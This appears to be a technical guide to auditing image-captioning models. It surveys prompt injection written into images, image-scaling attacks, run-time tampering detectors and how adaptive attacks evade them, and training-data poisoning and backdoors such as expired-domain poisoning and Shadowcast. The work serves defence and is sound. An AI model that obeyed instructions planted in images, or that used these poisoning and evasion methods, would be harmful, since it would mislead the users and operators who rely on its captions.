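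| Model | Missed without attack | Missed with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate is the difference between the two miss rates, although the published figures for Claude 3 Opus differ slightly from this calculation. The rates combine all three placements, so they do not isolate the effect of text in the image. Faint lettering worked about as well as clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but on Claude 3 Opus it reduced the miss rate from 69% to 14%.

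The researchers also tried adding a reminder about ethical standards to the request and having a second copy of the model check the first answer. Neither measure helped three of the four models. The reminder reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

One scoring rule in this study would be unsuitable for a captioning audit. Clusmann and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if it reported no disease but added that the model had ignored the disease as instructed. A doctor would notice that remark, but a pipeline that stores only the first few words would keep just the false finding. Even with the remark, the model had followed the instruction.

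Models that are better at reading text and following instructions can be more vulnerable to instructions placed in an image. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, added instructions to a photograph of a tiger. Every model could read the text. The open models with up to 32 billion parameters did not follow it, but GPT-4, Qwen-VL-Max and a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA did. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder instruction to describe a different animal.

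Zhu then tested the large LLaVA model on 500 photographs of pets, using lettering faint enough to stay within the perturbation budgets common in pixel attacks. Without an attack, the model identified 91.0% of the breeds correctly. When the lettering named a wrong breed, the model chose that breed in up to 37.6% of cases with a budget of 8, 65.4% with 16 and 76.6% with 32.

A captioner that receives no typed request may be especially easy to mislead. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo only photographs with instructions written in them. Clearly visible instructions replaced the description in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on the wording, and hard-to-see instructions did so in up to 64%.

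Models current in 2026 vary widely in how often they follow instructions written in images. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues measured how often such instructions made a model take an action the attacker wanted, such as a bank transfer. They tried seven fixed wordings, then pooled every wording found by human experts and two automated adaptive attacks. The pooled test covered only banking tasks and counted a case as a success if any wording worked.

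| Model | Fixed wordings | Pooled adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 12.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 49.2% | 97.8% |

In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that plain written instructions triggered unauthorised actions in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adapted instructions did so in 47%, 47% and 85% of cases, respectively.

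As with pixel attacks, a 0% success rate for a weak attack is poor evidence of safety. It is even weaker evidence for captioning, because these attacks had to produce an exact command in the right format, which is probably harder than producing a false caption.

The size of the lettering matters up to a point. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) tested harmful requests written in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1.2% of them when the letters were 6 pixels high and 21.6% at 10 pixels, and larger letters did not raise the rate further. Models often refuse harmful requests even when they can read them, so these rates may understate how often a model would follow a harmless-looking instruction about a caption.

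### Text that appears when an image is resized

Many systems shrink large images before the model receives them. Reducing a picture from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels a side leaves one pixel for every 16. The software computes each new pixel from several old ones, often giving some more weight than others.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) compares shrinking an image to copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by sampling it at regular intervals. If the pattern changes too quickly between samples, the copy shows a pattern that was never on the ribbon. An attacker can use the same effect to make words appear in the smaller image that a person does not see at full size.

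Trail of Bits, a security company, showed that this worked on Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on a phone and several other products. One of them, Vertex AI Studio, showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. The company advises operators to limit the size of uploads and avoid shrinking images. If operators must shrink images, it advises letting users see the exact image that the model receives. Switching resizing methods is not a reliable fix.

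Image size can determine which words a model reads, even when a person can read all the text. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which thin outlines spelled one phrase and soft shading spelled another in the same place. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read both phrases in 96% of the images. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined phrase but read the shaded one in at most 1% of cases. At 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded phrase in 94% to 100% of cases.

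### An audit procedure

The auditor first saves the image exactly as the captioner receives it, after any cropping, resizing and compression. A commercial service may resize images internally, where the operator can't save the result. In that case, the operator can reject uploads above the largest size the service accepts without resizing.

The auditor then runs text recognition software on the saved image, the full-size original, and copies at other sizes. A person should check any words that appear only in a reduced copy, because ordinary photographs rarely gain words when they shrink. Recognition software may miss faint lettering that the captioner can read, so the auditor should also ask the captioner to list all the text it finds. Lu, Yin and Huang similarly use a model to read the words and recognition software to locate them.

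Next, the auditor covers the text with the surrounding colour and compares the captions from before and after. Covering part of a picture can change its caption for other reasons, so a third copy should have a patch of the same size over an area without text. If the caption changes from "bicycle" to "fire extinguisher" only when the words are covered, the words are the likely cause. The mask could also have removed a pixel perturbation in the same place. The auditor can check for this by writing the same words on a clean copy of the photograph.

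This comparison can expose a suspicious image, but it does not show how often the captioner fails. To measure the failure rate, the auditor takes a random sample of the system's images and adds a neutral phrase to one copy of each, a false label to another and an instruction to a third. The text should vary in size, contrast and position.

The neutral phrase shows whether the mere presence of text has an effect. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), signs with an attacker's text succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o and 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a sign wishing people a nice day never succeeded. Testing correct labels is also useful, because a captioner that names objects much better when they carry correct labels is relying on the labels. *VisualTrust* (2026), a study of on-screen text in video, describes a benchmark that compares no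 text, agreeing text and contradictory text.

A caption counts as misreading if it describes the object named on the false label as present in the scene and the caption of the clean image does not. A caption that only quotes the label is correct. A test for obedience should use an instruction that names no object, because a captioner could mention a named object through misreading alone. A harmless instruction to write in another language works well, since a caption that only quotes it stays in the original language.

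*AVERT* (2026), which tests a defence against prompt injection, uses a similar comparison for one type of attack. The attack counts as successful only if the attacker's text appears in the answer for the altered image and not in the answer for the clean one. In a captioning audit, that rule would need an exception for quotations.

The table shows invented results for 400 photographs.

| Version of the photograph | False label presented as real | Instruction obeyed | Main object missing or wrong |
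|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 4 (1%) | 0 | 12 (3%) |
| Neutral phrase | 4 (1%) | 0 | 16 (4%) |
| False label | 72 (18%) | Not tested | 60 (15%) |
| False label, masked | 6 (1.5%) | Not tested | 20 (5%) |
| Instruction | 4 (1%) | 28 (7%) | 18 (4.5%) |
| Instruction, masked | 4 (1%) | 0 | 20 (5%) |

This captioner misreads labels more often than it follows instructions. A single combined score would not have shown this difference. A count of missing objects would not have shown it either, because a caption in the wrong language can still name the right object.

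Lu, Yin and Huang use two rates to judge a countermeasure, and both also work for masking:

recovery rate = attack-caused errors that masking corrects / all attack-caused errors

harm rate = captions correct despite the attack that masking makes wrong / all captions correct despite the attack

In the invented test, 60 captions got the main object wrong after the auditor added the false label, and 340 got it right. Suppose that 50 of the 60 had been right before the label was added. If masking the label corrects 45 of those 50, the recovery rate is 90%. If masking makes 6 of the 340 correct captions wrong, the harm rate is about 1.8%.

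### When the words matter

Masking the text in the extinguisher photograph hides the false "bicycle" sticker but also the tag with the inspection date. The words may be the main reason for storing an image of a road sign, medicine label or chart.

Lu, Yin and Huang measured how much replacing or deleting suspicious text reduces normal performance, using 1,000 questions that required a model to read text in ordinary images. Their method replaces the suspicious text with irrelevant words in two different copies of the image. It accepts a new answer only if the model gives it for both copies, and otherwise keeps the original answer. On Qwen2.5-VL, this preserved about 80% of normal performance. Across the three open models, deleting the text preserved 37 to 42 percentage points less than their method did.

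The same method had a harm rate of only 0.5% to 1.1% on the attack benchmarks, which mostly asked about objects and scenes. That is weak evidence of how much harm it would do on a collection of labels and forms. The auditor should therefore measure harm on images from the system being audited, including a separate group in which the text is essential.

For such images, masking is better as a test than as a permanent step in the pipeline. The operator can keep two records for each photograph: a description of the scene made from the masked copy, and a transcript of the visible words, marked as a quotation. The transcript needs its own check before another model receives it, because copying an instruction out of a photograph can make it more dangerous. Models follow typed instructions more readily than instructions shown in an image. In one test by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, attacks with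 fixed wordings succeeded in 75.0% of cases on GPT-5.4 mini when given as typed text and never when given as images.

Masking all the text in a chart leaves bars or lines without names or values, so the auditor can instead mask one region at a time and see which statements in the caption change. If a false title leads the captioner to describe falling sales as rising, the description of the trend should change when the auditor masks the title.

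Masking cannot show whether the words in an image are true. The date on the extinguisher's tag disappears from the caption when the tag is masked, whether the date is true or false, so the auditor has to check it against the inspection log or an earlier photograph.

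## Checking images for tampering as they are captioned

An auditor can measure how often a captioner fails by altering test images, but the operator also needs to detect tampering in incoming images. The operator usually has no original for comparison, so most run-time checks compare the image with altered copies of itself. A slight blur or a few missing pixels often disrupts an adversarial perturbation but barely affects the description of an ordinary photograph. The best published check caught over 90% of attacked images in its own tests and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones, so if attacks are rare, nearly all the images it flags will be clean.

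### Captioning several copies and taking a vote

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SmoothVLM, a defence against adversarial patches. A patch is a small area of an image that the attacker can change as much as they like, such as a printed sticker. SmoothVLM makes up to ten copies of the image, blacks out a random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each, and has the model describe every copy. It then takes a majority vote and returns one description from the winning group.

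If each copy has a probability α of escaping the attack, independently of the others, the probability that at least half of N copies escape is

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, P is 99.4%. With α = 0.4, it is only 37%, slightly worse than a single copy would do. Voting therefore helps only if the masking disrupts the attack in most copies.

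In tests on 300 patch attacks that had all succeeded against the unprotected model, SmoothVLM reduced the success rate to between 0% and 5%. It recovered the meaning of the original description in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases, depending on the settings and the model, so a description can still be wrong even when the attack fails.

The main drawback is the processing time. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) measured 52.7 seconds per image for SmoothVLM with ten copies, compared with 1.8 seconds for an ordinary caption. The operator has to run the check on every image, although nearly all of them are clean.

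### Checking the embeddings before the captions

VALD, the defence that Kadvil and colleagues developed, also uses ten altered copies but captions them only if the image looks suspicious. The copies have slightly cropped edges, some blacked-out pixels, a blur or JPEG compression. The captioner's image encoder computes embeddings for the original and all the copies in one batch, and VALD averages the similarity between the original and each copy:

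S(x) = (1/K) Σₖ sim( z(x), z(Tₖ(x)) ), with K = 10

Here z(x) is the embedding of the image x, and Tₖ(x) is its k-th altered copy. If S(x) is at or above a threshold τ, VALD treats the image as clean and keeps its ordinary caption. Kadvil and colleagues set τ so that 5% of known clean images fall below it. Setting τ this way requires no examples of attacks, but gives a false positive rate of about 5% at this stage.

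In an invented example with one blurred copy of each photograph, the clean extinguisher photograph has the embedding (1, 2, 2). Blurring changes it to (1, 2, 3), which gives a similarity of 0.98. A perturbation has moved the attacked photograph's embedding to (5, 2, −2), close to that of a bicycle. Blurring disrupts the perturbation and moves the embedding part of the way back, to (3, 2, 1), which gives a similarity of 0.79. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the two photographs.

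If an image falls below the threshold, the captioner describes the original and all ten copies. VALD turns the captions into embeddings and computes the similarity between every pair. Each caption then has a row of similarities to the whole set, which VALD scales to add up to 1. It compares two such rows, Qᵢ and Qⱼ, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

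D(Qᵢ‖Qⱼ) = Σₓ Qᵢ(x) log( Qᵢ(x) / Qⱼ(x) )

Suppose two captions mention an extinguisher and have a similarity of 0.9, while a third mentions a bicycle and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The scaled rows are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and (0.08, 0.08, 0.83). The divergence between the two extinguisher rows is about 0.005, but between an extinguisher row and the bicycle row it is as high as 1.5. If any divergence exceeds a second threshold, VALD treats the image as attacked.

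Finally, a larger language model, Gemma 3 27B in the tests, merges the eleven captions into one. It receives only the text and is instructed to keep what most captions agree on and drop details that appear in only one or a few. In one example, the caption of an attacked photograph described a coconut beauty product, but the captions of the copies described a snowy park with a bench, and the merged caption described the park.

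An image that passes the embedding check takes 1.9 seconds in total, and one that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds. If 95% of the images are clean, the average is 3.8 seconds.

Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on three small open captioners with 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16. They used three attacks: MixAttack, M-Attack and MF-ii, the 2023 feature-matching attack by Zhao and colleagues. MF-ii and MixAttack had access to the image encoder. They scored each caption by its similarity in meaning to human-written captions. With LLaVA as the captioner, MF-ii reduced the average score from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD raised it to 0.716. VALD flagged 91.2% to 99.9% of attacked images (its recall), depending on the captioner and attack, and passed 93% to 96% of clean images.

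Most of the missed attacks seem to have barely changed the caption. When the researchers ran the full defence on every image, the scores on attacked images rose by at most 0.002.

### How a single transformation can fail

Kadvil and colleagues also ran VALD with one kind of altered copy at a time. The table shows the resulting caption scores for LLaVA.

| Attack | No defence | Cropping only | Masking only | Blur only | VALD's mixture |
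|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.716 | 0.694 | 0.718 | 0.716 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.697 | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.359 | 0.687 | 0.707 | 0.673 |

Cropping worked well against two of the attacks and did nothing against M-Attack, whose developers had used crops in computing the perturbation.

Blur alone scored higher than the mixture against all three attacks, but none of them was built to survive blur. An operator who used only blur because of these scores could repeat the mistake made with cropping. The mixture performs somewhat worse against known attacks, but an attack has to survive several transformations at once to get past it.

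More copies don't always help. Against M-Attack, the score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. If many copies produce the same error, the merging model may keep it in the final caption. In one test, a photograph showed two motorcycles, but the captions for most of the altered copies described three, and so did the merged caption.

VALD also becomes less effective as perturbations get stronger. Against M-Attack, it scored 0.702 at a perturbation budget of 8, 0.673 at 16 and 0.623 at 24. SmoothVLM did better at 24, scoring 0.648. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing run-time defences for CLIP-style models degrade sharply as attacks become stronger. Its method adjusts the strength of the correction for each image.

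Another approach is to vary the question without changing the image. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) rephrase the request, split it into smaller questions and combine the answers that agree. They report consistent gains on captioning and other tasks without retraining the model.

### Making the encoder harder to mislead

FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced, replaces the captioner's image encoder with a more resistant one. It does not flag anything. Training minimises

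L(x) = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, φ is the new one, and ε is the perturbation budget. For each training image, the computer searches for the perturbation that pushes the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean image. It then adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. Clean images keep roughly their old embeddings, so the operator can install the new encoder without retraining the rest of the captioner.

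In the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu (2026) warns that retraining against attacks takes substantial computing and may not protect against all of them. FARE took only about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP. How well it protects depends on the attacker's goal. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 images per sentence. The attack succeeded every time with the original encoder, but an encoder trained at a budget of 4 blocked every attack at that budget.

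An attacker who only wanted to spoil the description did much better. The researchers measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. On clean photographs from the MSCOCO collection, the resistant encoder lowered LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 102.4. Under attack at a budget of 4, the score was 3.1 with the original encoder and 40.9 with the resistant one. Most of the damage came from attacks computed on the protected model itself. Perturbations computed on the original model had almost no effect on the protected one, which scored 105.3.

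FARE's training budget of 4 is far below the 16 usual in attacks on captioners. Kadvil and colleagues tested FARE at 16 and compared it with the other defences on LLaVA.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothVLM | FARE | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.672 | 0.723 |
| MF-ii | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.570 | 0.716 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.586 | 0.701 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.517 | 0.673 |

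These scores measure general meaning, so they are probably of little use for detecting a wrong date or serial number. An operator also needs access to the captioner's internals to use FARE or VALD's embedding check. With a commercial captioner, the operator can still caption several copies of an image and compare the captions.

### Redrawing the image from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks an image without relying on altered copies. The captioner describes the image, an image generator draws a new picture from that description, and an image encoder compares the two pictures. MirrorCheck flags the image if the similarity is below a threshold. For example, if the caption of an extinguisher photograph mentions a bicycle, the generator draws a bicycle, and the similarity is low.

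A simpler check is to measure the CLIP similarity between an image and its caption, but Fares and colleagues found this barely better than guessing. It was right 51% to 62% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. One likely reason is that a perturbation that causes errors in the captioner's encoder also causes them in CLIP, which then scores the image as similar to the false caption. MirrorCheck was right 79% to 98% of the time on six of the seven vision-language models tested.

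On the seventh, MiniGPT-4, it was right only 66% of the time. JailGuard, the earlier method from which VALD takes its caption comparison, was right 85% of the time on MiniGPT-4. It also did better than the basic version of MirrorCheck on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The best check therefore depends on the captioner, and operators should compare several on the one they use.

MirrorCheck's accuracy also depends on the encoder it uses to compare images. In one test with the captioner UniDiffuser, it used a single CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, and flagged 63.6% of clean images but only 36.8% of attacked ones. The attack had probably used the same encoder, which would make the attacked photograph resemble the picture drawn from the false caption. Four other encoders each detected 87% to 92% of the same attacks. Combining encoders reduces the risk of relying on one that the attack also used, but the combined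 version still wrongly flagged 10.3% of clean images with BLIP and 16.7% with Img2Prompt.

MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image. Running the image generator for fewer steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds but slightly lowers accuracy. Setting the threshold as Fares and colleagues did requires examples of both attacked and clean images. MirrorCheck could in principle also test whether someone has edited a stored caption, which VALD's embedding check cannot do because it never uses the stored text. MirrorCheck would probably miss a wrong inspection date, though, because the image generated from the caption would still show an extinguisher with a tag.

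### Why most flags are false

Precision is the share of flagged images that an attacker altered. Kadvil and colleagues report a precision of 1 for every attack and captioner in their main detection results. Each of those test sets held only attacked images, so even a program that flagged every image would have had a precision of 1. In a further test where 95% of the images were clean, VALD found every attack, but its precision was about 0.57.

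In most collections, attacks are probably much rarer than one image in twenty. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 images are attacked, and a check has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 flags are correct, a precision of 0.19%. At one minute per flagged image, a person would need 835 hours to review them all.

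Accuracy, the share of all images that a check classifies correctly, hides this problem. Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck's accuracy improved as the share of clean images rose to 99.9%. At that share, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. An auditor should ask for recall and false positive rate separately, then combine them with the operator's estimate of how common attacks are to calculate precision.

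For half of the flags in the example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 clean images. A test on 1,000 clean images cannot show that the rate is this low, because a check that wrongly flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.3%. The operator needs tens of thousands of trusted images from the collection itself.

Adding a second check reduces false flags only to the extent that the two checks make different mistakes. VALD's embedding check wrongly flagged about 5% of clean images, and its caption comparison lowered that rate by only 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Some clean images apparently produce both unstable embeddings and unstable captions. A check based on different evidence, such as an earlier copy of the file, would probably clear more of them.

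The threshold also has to suit the images. When Kadvil and colleagues applied thresholds from MSCOCO to another photograph collection, VALD still caught nearly all the attacks but flagged more clean images. Scanned forms and charts differ from everyday photographs much more than these two collections do from each other, so an operator should set a separate threshold for each kind of image.

### Attackers who know about the check

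Researchers have tested these defences against adaptive attacks very unevenly.

| Defence | Adaptive test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | Attacks computed on the protected model, budgets of 2 and 4 | No chosen sentence appeared, but caption quality fell by more than half at a budget of 4 |
| SmoothVLM | Patches only | Very low success rates |
| MirrorCheck | Ten image-target pairs, budget of 8 | 71% to 99% accuracy |
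| MirrorCheck | Attacker knew every encoder in use | 50% to 85% accuracy |
| VALD | None against the whole pipeline | Unknown |

Sun and colleagues say that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image, because they found adaptive versions very hard to stop. Whole-image perturbations are the kind that change captions on current commercial models. SmoothVLM did well against them in tests by Kadvil and colleagues, but those attacks were not designed to defeat it.

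The two results for MirrorCheck come from the same paper and differ mainly in the attack's objective and the encoders the defender used. Fares and colleagues conclude that the method is robust, but ten image pairs are too few to support a figure such as 99%, and an accuracy of 50% offers little protection. Evading the check did weaken the attack, producing captions less similar to the attacker's target than those from an ordinary attack.

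The closest thing to an adaptive test of VALD is M-Attack, which completely defeated cropping, one of VALD's four transformations. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about the other three. Its detector also measures how much an image's embedding changes under weak transformations, and combines this with the image's similarity to 70 general text prompts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on CLIP models that classify small images and do not write captions.

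The test measured how often the detector scored an attacked image higher than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. With one encoder and three types of attack, the figure was 98% or higher when the attacker ignored the detector, and 77% to 86% when the attacker took it into account. Four older detectors did worse, at 62% to 78%. If VALD's embedding check weakened by a similar amount, its recall would no longer exceed 90%, but nobody has published that measurement.

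### Flagging, re-captioning or blocking

The response to a flag should depend on the consequences of wrongly flagging an image and on how much harm a false caption could do. With a precision near 0.19%, a single flag is weak evidence that an image was attacked.

Flagging records the suspicion and leaves the image and its caption in use. It suits a first trial of a check, when the operator doesn't yet know the false positive rate. Flags are also more informative in groups. If a supplier sends 200 photographs and the false positive rate is 5%, the operator should expect about ten flags if none has been tampered with. Sixty would justify inspecting the supplier, unless trusted images of the same kind produce as many.

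Re-captioning replaces the suspicious caption with one merged from the captions of several altered copies of the image. This is usually the best automatic response, because a false flag mostly wastes computing time. At the speeds Kadvil and colleagues measured, VALD would need about 820 hours on one graphics processor for the million images in the example, compared with 500 hours for plain captioning and about 14,600 for SmoothVLM. Running the full defence on every clean image raised LLaVA's average caption score slightly, from 0.722 to 0.733.

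However, merging can remove true details. If only two of eleven captions mention the inspection date on the extinguisher's tag, the merged caption may leave it out. The operator should keep the original caption, the similarity score, the threshold and the captioner's version alongside the new caption, so that a person can later see what changed.

Blocking keeps the image out of the index. In the example, it would stop 95 attacked images and 49,995 legitimate ones, so few operators could accept it as an automatic rule. An attacker also learns that the image failed the check and can keep submitting new versions until one passes. Blocking makes sense when a false caption could cause serious harm and a replacement image is easy to get, or when other evidence supports the flag, such as a mismatch with an earlier copy.

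An operator can also respond differently to different parts of a caption. For the extinguisher photograph, the system could publish the merged description of the scene immediately but withhold the inspection date until a person has read the tag.

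## Finding planted image-caption pairs in a model's training data

If an attacker plants misleading image-caption pairs in a captioner's training data, the captioner may misdescribe unaltered photographs. Checks for fragile pixel changes can't catch this because the photographs contain none. In published tests, the best filter for planted pairs removed 98% of them on average, along with about 5% of the clean pairs. However, it failed to find one type of attack when planted pairs made up less than 5% of the data.

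How much an auditor can check depends on whether they have access to the training data, only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or only an API that accepts images and returns captions.

### How false pairs teach a false association

The kind of training that CLIP uses, which compares every image in a batch with every caption, is called contrastive training. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, as

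L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ log [ exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ/τ) ] − (1/2N) Σₖ log [ exp(sₖₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼₖ/τ) ]

where N is the number of pairs in the batch, sⱼₖ is the similarity between image j and caption k, and τ is a number that controls how strongly the model favours the most similar match. The fraction in the first half is the probability that the model gives to an image's own caption. The second half does the same for each caption's own image.

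Suppose a batch contains captions about an extinguisher, a bicycle and a dog, and τ is 0.1. A photograph of the extinguisher has similarities of 0.38, 0.19 and 0.10 to them, so the model gives them probabilities of 83%, 12% and 5%. The photograph contributes −log 0.83, or about 0.19, to the first sum if it came with the extinguisher caption, and 2.09 if an attacker paired it with the bicycle caption.

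A training step raises the similarity between an image and its caption with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that caption. Here 1 − p is 0.17 for the true pair and 0.88 for the false one, so the effect is about five times as strong for the false pair. The same step lowers the photograph's similarity to the extinguisher caption, which now counts as a wrong answer.

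Thousands of correctly captioned images of extinguishers would normally outweigh one such pair. An attacker can avoid this by choosing something that hardly occurs in the clean data, such as one particular photograph or a small coloured patch used as a backdoor trigger. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.0001% of the training pairs, or three in three million, was enough to attack a single photograph, while planting a patch backdoor took 0.01%.

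A captioner that generates text learns to predict each word of a training caption from the image and the words before it. Its loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Suppose the extinguisher photograph comes with the caption "a bicycle beside a grey door". The captioner might give "bicycle" a probability of 0.001 and "door" a probability of 0.8. "Bicycle" then adds 6.9 to the loss and "door" adds 0.2, so training mostly makes "bicycle" more likely for such images.

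An attacker can leave most of a caption true. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes TrojVLM, an attack that puts a trigger patch in the image and inserts a target phrase into the original caption. TrojVLM also changes the training loss to keep the captions fluent and accurate, so the attacker must control the training itself.

Fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller dataset, is enough to plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with 3,000 image-text pairs, training only the adaptor, which connects the image encoder to the language model. One pass through the data took about eight minutes. A captioner can therefore contain a backdoor even if its image encoder came from a trusted source.

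### Replacing images at lapsed web addresses

The attacker still has to get the pairs into somebody's training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with public datasets such as LAION-5B, which list web addresses and captions but not the images themselves. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. People who download the dataset afterwards get the new images with the old captions.

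In August 2022, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs. Buying enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the dataset would have cost no more than $60. An attacker who buys them can replace the images but not the captions, though they can choose image addresses whose captions already suit the attack. To make a model mistake one photograph for a bicycle, they would put that photograph at addresses with captions about bicycles.

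Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. The model gave the targeted photograph the attacker's label in 60% of cases. This estimate is rough because it comes from one trained model and ten target labels. A similar attack made an image safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe in over 90% of cases.

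The researchers also bought expired domains from ten datasets, logged the requests to them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. In LAION-400M, the images at about 175 million addresses had changed within months of its release, but none of the changes they examined looked malicious. A changed image is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. A published hash, which is a fingerprint computed from each file, can still reveal the change.

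If someone adds false text to a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, the text stays in the snapshot even if moderators correct the article minutes later. Datasets built from that snapshot can then include the false text.

### Pairs whose captions fit the image

A person who compared captions with images could spot an extinguisher labelled as a bicycle. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that avoids this mismatch. To make a captioner describe extinguishers as bicycles, the attacker would take photographs of bicycles with truthful captions and use feature matching to move the photographs' embeddings close to those of extinguishers. A reviewer sees a bicycle and a correct caption, but the captioner learns to connect extinguisher-like embeddings with text about bicycles.

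Xu and colleagues added planted image-caption pairs to a fine-tuning set of 3,500 image descriptions for the captioner LLaVA-1.5. With 50 planted pairs, the model mistook Donald Trump for Joe Biden in over 95% of new photographs, and a check-engine light for a low-fuel light in over 80%. With 30 pairs, the attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The same method made the model give persuasive false accounts, describing junk food as healthy or video games as good for physical health. Human raters found the text coherent. The video-game result should be compared with that of the model trained only on clean data, which already made the same claim for about half of the test images.

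The planted pairs hardly changed the model's scores on two general benchmarks, so an ordinary quality test would probably have missed them. Pairs made with a different model's encoder also worked, though less well, and the attack still worked on three of the four tasks after the training images were compressed as JPEGs. But 50 pairs made up 1.4% of this small training set, so a captioner fine-tuned on a million pairs might require many more.

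*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different filters find planted pairs. A CLIP similarity filter removes pairs whose image and text match poorly. VDC uses a pretrained vision-language model to check whether the text is consistent with the image. The paper's own filter, also called TraceGuard, compares each pair with the rest of the dataset. The table gives the share of planted pairs that each filter removed.

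| Attack | CLIP similarity | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Targeted poisoning of chosen images | 100% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 100% |
| TrojVLM | 6.6% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Concept-guided backdoor | 7.9% | 14.8% | 100% |

On these attacks, the CLIP filter also removed about 4% to 5% of clean pairs, while VDC removed 10% to 31% and TraceGuard up to 7.4%. An auditor who relied on CLIP similarity would have found no Shadowcast pairs. Reading the captions more carefully would not help much, because they accurately describe what a person sees in the images.

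### Backdoors in captioning models

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, showed that poisoned data could plant a backdoor in an image-captioning model. They used an object detector to find objects in each image, added faint noise to those areas, and replaced the captions with "you are under attack". The noise depends on the objects, so every image has a different trigger.

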